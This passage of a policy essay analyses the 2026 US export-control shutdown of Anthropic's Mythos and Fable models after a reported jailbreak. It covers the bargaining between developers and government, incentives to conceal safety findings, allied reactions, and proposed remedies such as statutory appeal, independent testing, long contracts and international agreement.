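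OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary. In an executive order of 2 June, President Trump had asked agencies to design a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before a wider release, and had expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing. But officials had taken a competitor's models off the market two weeks earlier. OpenAI said it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default.

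Fortune (2026) reports that the company received approval for a public release on 9 July, after making changes that Altman did not describe. Without knowing what changed, outsiders cannot judge how much the 13-day delay improved safety.

Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau, described the threat behind the voluntary scheme more openly at a House hearing in July. He said companies now knew that the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's process (S&P Global (2026)).

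### What each side could withhold, and what it gained

| Party | What it could withhold | What it gained |
|---|---|---|
| US government | Permission to serve foreign nationals, which in practice meant permission to serve anyone | A new safeguard, earlier access to models, reports of misuse and a threat it can use again |
| Anthropic | Staff time, technical advice and early access beyond what the law required | The return of its models and a part in defining what counts as a serious jailbreak |
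| OpenAI | Its consent to a limited launch, which no known order required | A public release without a recall, and a part in designing the process for later models |

The government could do much more damage quickly. Anthropic, which private investors valued at $965 billion, had just filed confidentially to go public. Bove (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that open hostility and the risk of another shutdown could have obstructed the sale. Delay was therefore very costly for Anthropic, and it had no realistic exit abroad.

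But the penalty also hurt the government, and officials could not comfortably have maintained it for months. Mythos went offline for everyone, including American companies that used it to protect banks, networks and other infrastructure. The government restored access for such organisations first, which suggests that it felt the loss. Rozenshtein adds that a long ban could have shaken confidence in the American AI industry.

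Anthropic got its models back but ended up with more obligations than it had before the order. In the safeguard example, the state pays the firm 20 to accept a cost of 10. With Anthropic, the government instead imposed a penalty and then offered to remove it. The state can get a safeguard this way without paying for it, but because officials don't have to pay, they can also demand one that isn't worth its cost. The new classifier may be an example, since it made the product less useful to programmers while blocking a technique that posed little extra danger.

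The wider commitments probably matter more for safety. Government testers who see a model weeks before its release can find a problem while it is still easy to fix. Whether they find problems that early depends on how developers respond to the way Anthropic's commitments came about.

### Whether developers will hide dangerous findings

The June order gives developers a reason to keep quiet about dangerous findings. Amazon reported a flaw, and about a day later the product was unavailable, although Kessler denied that a phone call had been the basis for the decision. Anthropic's candour may have counted against it, because it had repeatedly warned that models like Mythos were too dangerous for general release. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who said that Anthropic had described its product "as a munition in every press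 release" and that the government had taken it at its word.

Suppose that reporting a flaw is worth 5 to a developer, in goodwill and help with a repair, while a shutdown order would cost it 200. Reporting is then worthwhile only if the chance of an order is below 2.5 per cent. A developer might also avoid looking for flaws, or describe an alarming test result in mild language. A competitor has a reason to exaggerate a flaw it finds in a rival's model.

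This effect is inferred, since there is no known case of a developer suppressing a finding because of the June order, though successful suppression would be hard to detect. The closest evidence concerns lobbying. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) reports that an adviser who works with the leading developers told Politico they seemed to be "walking on eggshells", and that companies feared pressing the White House too hard could lead to export controls on them. Companies that are afraid to ask for clearer rules may also be afraid to volunteer bad news.

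Some evidence points the other way. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI showed officials GPT-5.6's abilities before launch and disclosed that in tests the model had found the beginnings of an attack on the Firefox and Chrome browsers. The model had not produced a working attack, and OpenAI judged that it remained below the company's own threshold for critical danger. Because the result was reassuring, the disclosure is only weak evidence that a company would disclose a frightening one.

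Anthropic's agreement also makes concealment riskier for the company, because officials can restore the controls if it fails to report malicious activity. The threat deters concealment only if officials can learn about the activity from someone else, as they learned about the jailbreak from Amazon.

### Whether allies will look elsewhere

Foreign governments had no say in the order, although their citizens and companies lost access to both models. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the shutdown as an example of what can happen when countries rely too heavily on certain models, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) collects reactions from European politicians. The British MP Al Carns complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable.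 Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that others could unplug infrastructure they controlled. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing capacity with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain.

If allies acted on these complaints, the United States would lose some of its leverage. Its controls are powerful because so many people depend on its products, but each use of the controls gives customers a reason to reduce that dependence. The threat of controls also hurts American sales. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) notes that the administration was running a programme at the time to sell allies packages of American chips, data centres and models.

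There is little evidence of actual switching. Politicians said they wanted alternatives, and Austria suggested giving Anthropic a European base, but such statements are easy to make. The European Commission published its plan for technological sovereignty on 3 June, nine days before the order, so the shutdown cannot have caused it. The Commission aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years and to attract about €422 billion of investment in technology over a decade, but it has not decided how to finance the plan. Epoch AI estimates that the United States and China together control about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure.

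Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Axios that Chinese models, especially those that customers can download and run themselves, would be an attractive back-up for some uses. But he thought no other country was close enough to the United States in data centres or chips to make the administration reconsider. It is therefore reasonable to expect American leverage to erode over the next decade, but that prospect did little to restrain officials in June.

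A back-up is easier to arrange than independence. Spencer Fane advises companies to write contracts that cover a sudden government shutdown and to make suppliers show that they can switch to another model. Paying for a back-up is the same kind of waste that Klein and colleagues described in publishers who pay for standby printing presses. Back-ups could also undermine the purpose of the controls. If foreign customers turn to downloadable models, which no government can switch off, officials will be less able to enforce safeguards on the models those customers use.

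### Whether firms come to prefer statute to discretion

The best-supported effect is that developers want formal rules. The Next Web reports that executives told Politico they considered the administration's improvised approach more damaging than anything its predecessor had proposed. Paul Lekas of the Software and Information Industry Association, a trade group whose members include leading AI companies, said there was "a real need for a formal process" and that the industry was preparing a coordinated push for a framework in an executive order or legislation. Many of these companies had recently welcomed a government that promised not to interfere with them.

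The companies' request is narrower than a general wish for regulation. A president can rewrite an executive order overnight, but not a statute. Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department adviser, described the administration's actions in June as "an almost complete moratorium on new releases", but OpenAI's public launch on 9 July made that look exaggerated. If officials approve models fairly quickly, companies may become less interested in legislation.

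The June order also cannot have persuaded Anthropic that government should be able to block models. Days earlier, Amodei had published an essay arguing for that power where third-party assessment found unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted the power in principle but said officials had used it without a fair and transparent process.

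#### The letter to Governor Newsom

Anthropic set out a process it would accept in a letter to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, on 15 October. Newsom had signed an executive order in September asking a working group how to strengthen the state's AI safety laws. Under the proposal, as described in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026), independent evaluators would report risks to the state's attorney general. If the attorney general saw a near-term risk of catastrophic harm, he could ask a court to pause the model's release, its use inside the company or further work on it.

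This goes further than the June order in one respect, because a Californian court could stop a developer from working on a model, whereas Lutnick only restricted who could use two finished models. But the attorney general would have to persuade a judge. Anthropic was willing to risk a harsher penalty in return for a hearing before someone independent of the officials seeking the penalty.

The company also proposed placing outside safety auditors inside leading developers. The developers would pay into a state-run fund, so the auditors would not depend directly on the companies they inspected. Large developers would publish risk reports at least every six months. Rozen (2026) notes in *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI models* that the letter repeated earlier proposals by the company.

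OpenAI wrote to Newsom five days later. It supported auditors and controls for shutting models down, but not court orders to block risky models. The two companies evidently agree that rules should be predictable but disagree about how much power the rules should give the state. Large developers may also favour rules that smaller competitors would struggle to afford. Long before June, Sacks had accused Anthropic of seeking such an advantage.

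A California law would not protect anyone from another letter like Lutnick's, because the Commerce Department acts under federal law. The state law would give a second government the power to stop a model. Anthropic is making a similar case in Washington, where it has circulated a draft federal bill.

### Remedies that bind both sides

In the June agreement, Anthropic made promises about its future models, while the government remained free to act again. A better arrangement would make it harder for the state to threaten a developer for unrelated reasons and for the developer to drop a safeguard once it has what it wants. Each of the four main remedies has a serious weakness.

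#### A statutory process with appeal

Congress could define the risks that justify stopping a model, require officials to state their evidence, and give the developer a chance to fix the problem and to appeal. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter that can serve as a checklist for such a law. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Members of Congress, 2026) asks what standard the department applied, whether other models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had been able to respond, and what would persuade officials to restore access.

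The strongest objection is that officials cannot wait weeks for a hearing if criminals are using a jailbreak to attack a power grid. A law could answer this by letting officials act at once but requiring a judge's approval to continue. Similarly, a US federal judge who grants an emergency order without hearing the other side must normally limit it to 14 days. Under that limit, the June controls would have expired on 26 June unless a judge had extended them.

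A time limit would not remove the problem entirely. Two weeks offline could still badly hurt a company, and officials may be tempted to call every dispute an emergency. Judges also tend to defer to secret evidence about national security.

The new law would have to be the only way to stop a model on safety grounds, because its process would achieve little if officials could avoid it by using an older law. The members of Congress asked whether Lutnick had followed the interagency and public notice process in the export control statute. Kessler told the House hearing that letters of this kind did not require interagency review.

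Courts are likely to face these questions even without a new law. On 12 November a coalition of online safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Congress has not set a standard for how dangerous a model must be to justify a halt, so judges in such cases have to rely on general legal principles.

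#### Independent testing

Much of the June dispute was about whether the jailbreak let people do anything they could not do with older models, which a laboratory could test. A tester whom both sides trusted might have settled the question in a day or two. CAISI has the expertise, but it belongs to the department that imposed the controls. Auditors paid from a common fund would be more independent of both the government and the developer.

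Testing can't prove that a model is safe. Before Fable's release, the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private groups helped test its safeguards for thousands of hours in total, but Amazon still found a bypass within days. Tests also don't determine how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic and the administration could have agreed on every result and still disagreed about whether to tolerate a narrow jailbreak. The proposed severity scale would help with such disagreements, but companies are drafting it for use on their own products, so a government has good reason to want its own version.

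#### Long contracts with fixed use terms

A long-term contract could settle what a government may do with a model and what the developer must supply. The developer might promise five years of updates and technical support, and the government might promise not to demand new uses during that time. Each side could then invest with less fear that the other would change the terms. Such a contract might have suited the Pentagon and Anthropic if they had agreed on autonomous weapons and surveillance.

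The main difficulty is that nobody knows what models will be able to do in five years. A limit that looks sensible now may prevent a valuable defensive use later, and a permission may cover something neither side imagined. Allowing renegotiation solves this but brings back the hold-up problem. Elected governments also have good reasons not to sign away their power to respond to new dangers.

Compensation can partly solve this problem. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable for damages after Congress changed banking rules that officials had promised to savings institutions. Congress could still change the law, but the government had to pay for breaking its promise. An AI contract could similarly entitle the developer to damages, although money would not restore a safety limit that the developer had signed the contract to protect.

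#### Agreement among states

If several governments adopted the same safeguard, a developer could not avoid it by moving between them. In the earlier example, a firm earning 65 refuses a safeguard that costs it 10, because staying would then bring it 55 and leaving is worth 60. If the other country requires the safeguard too, leaving is worth only 50, so the firm stays and accepts it. At the G7 summit on 17 June, Amodei urged leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter" over AI rules, and the allies' anger about Fable suggests that many would welcome a say in those rules.

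Companies cannot easily replace an agreement among governments with a private one. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* describes a suit that accuses leading developers of breaking antitrust law by agreeing to coordinate a slowdown. Even if the suit fails, the risk of similar ones may discourage developers from making safety commitments that depend on their rivals doing the same.

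An agreement among states may not hold if it leaves out one capable country, because that country could attract developers by demanding less. Including every country creates a worse danger, because developers could no longer escape the shared demands by moving, even if those demands were bad. If all the major governments insisted on unlimited military use, a developer that objected would have nowhere to go. States could reduce this danger by agreeing only on minimum safeguards, such as testing before release, and leaving developers free to refuse particular uses. But governments that want those uses would have to accept the restriction, and the Pentagon has already rejected a much smaller restriction.
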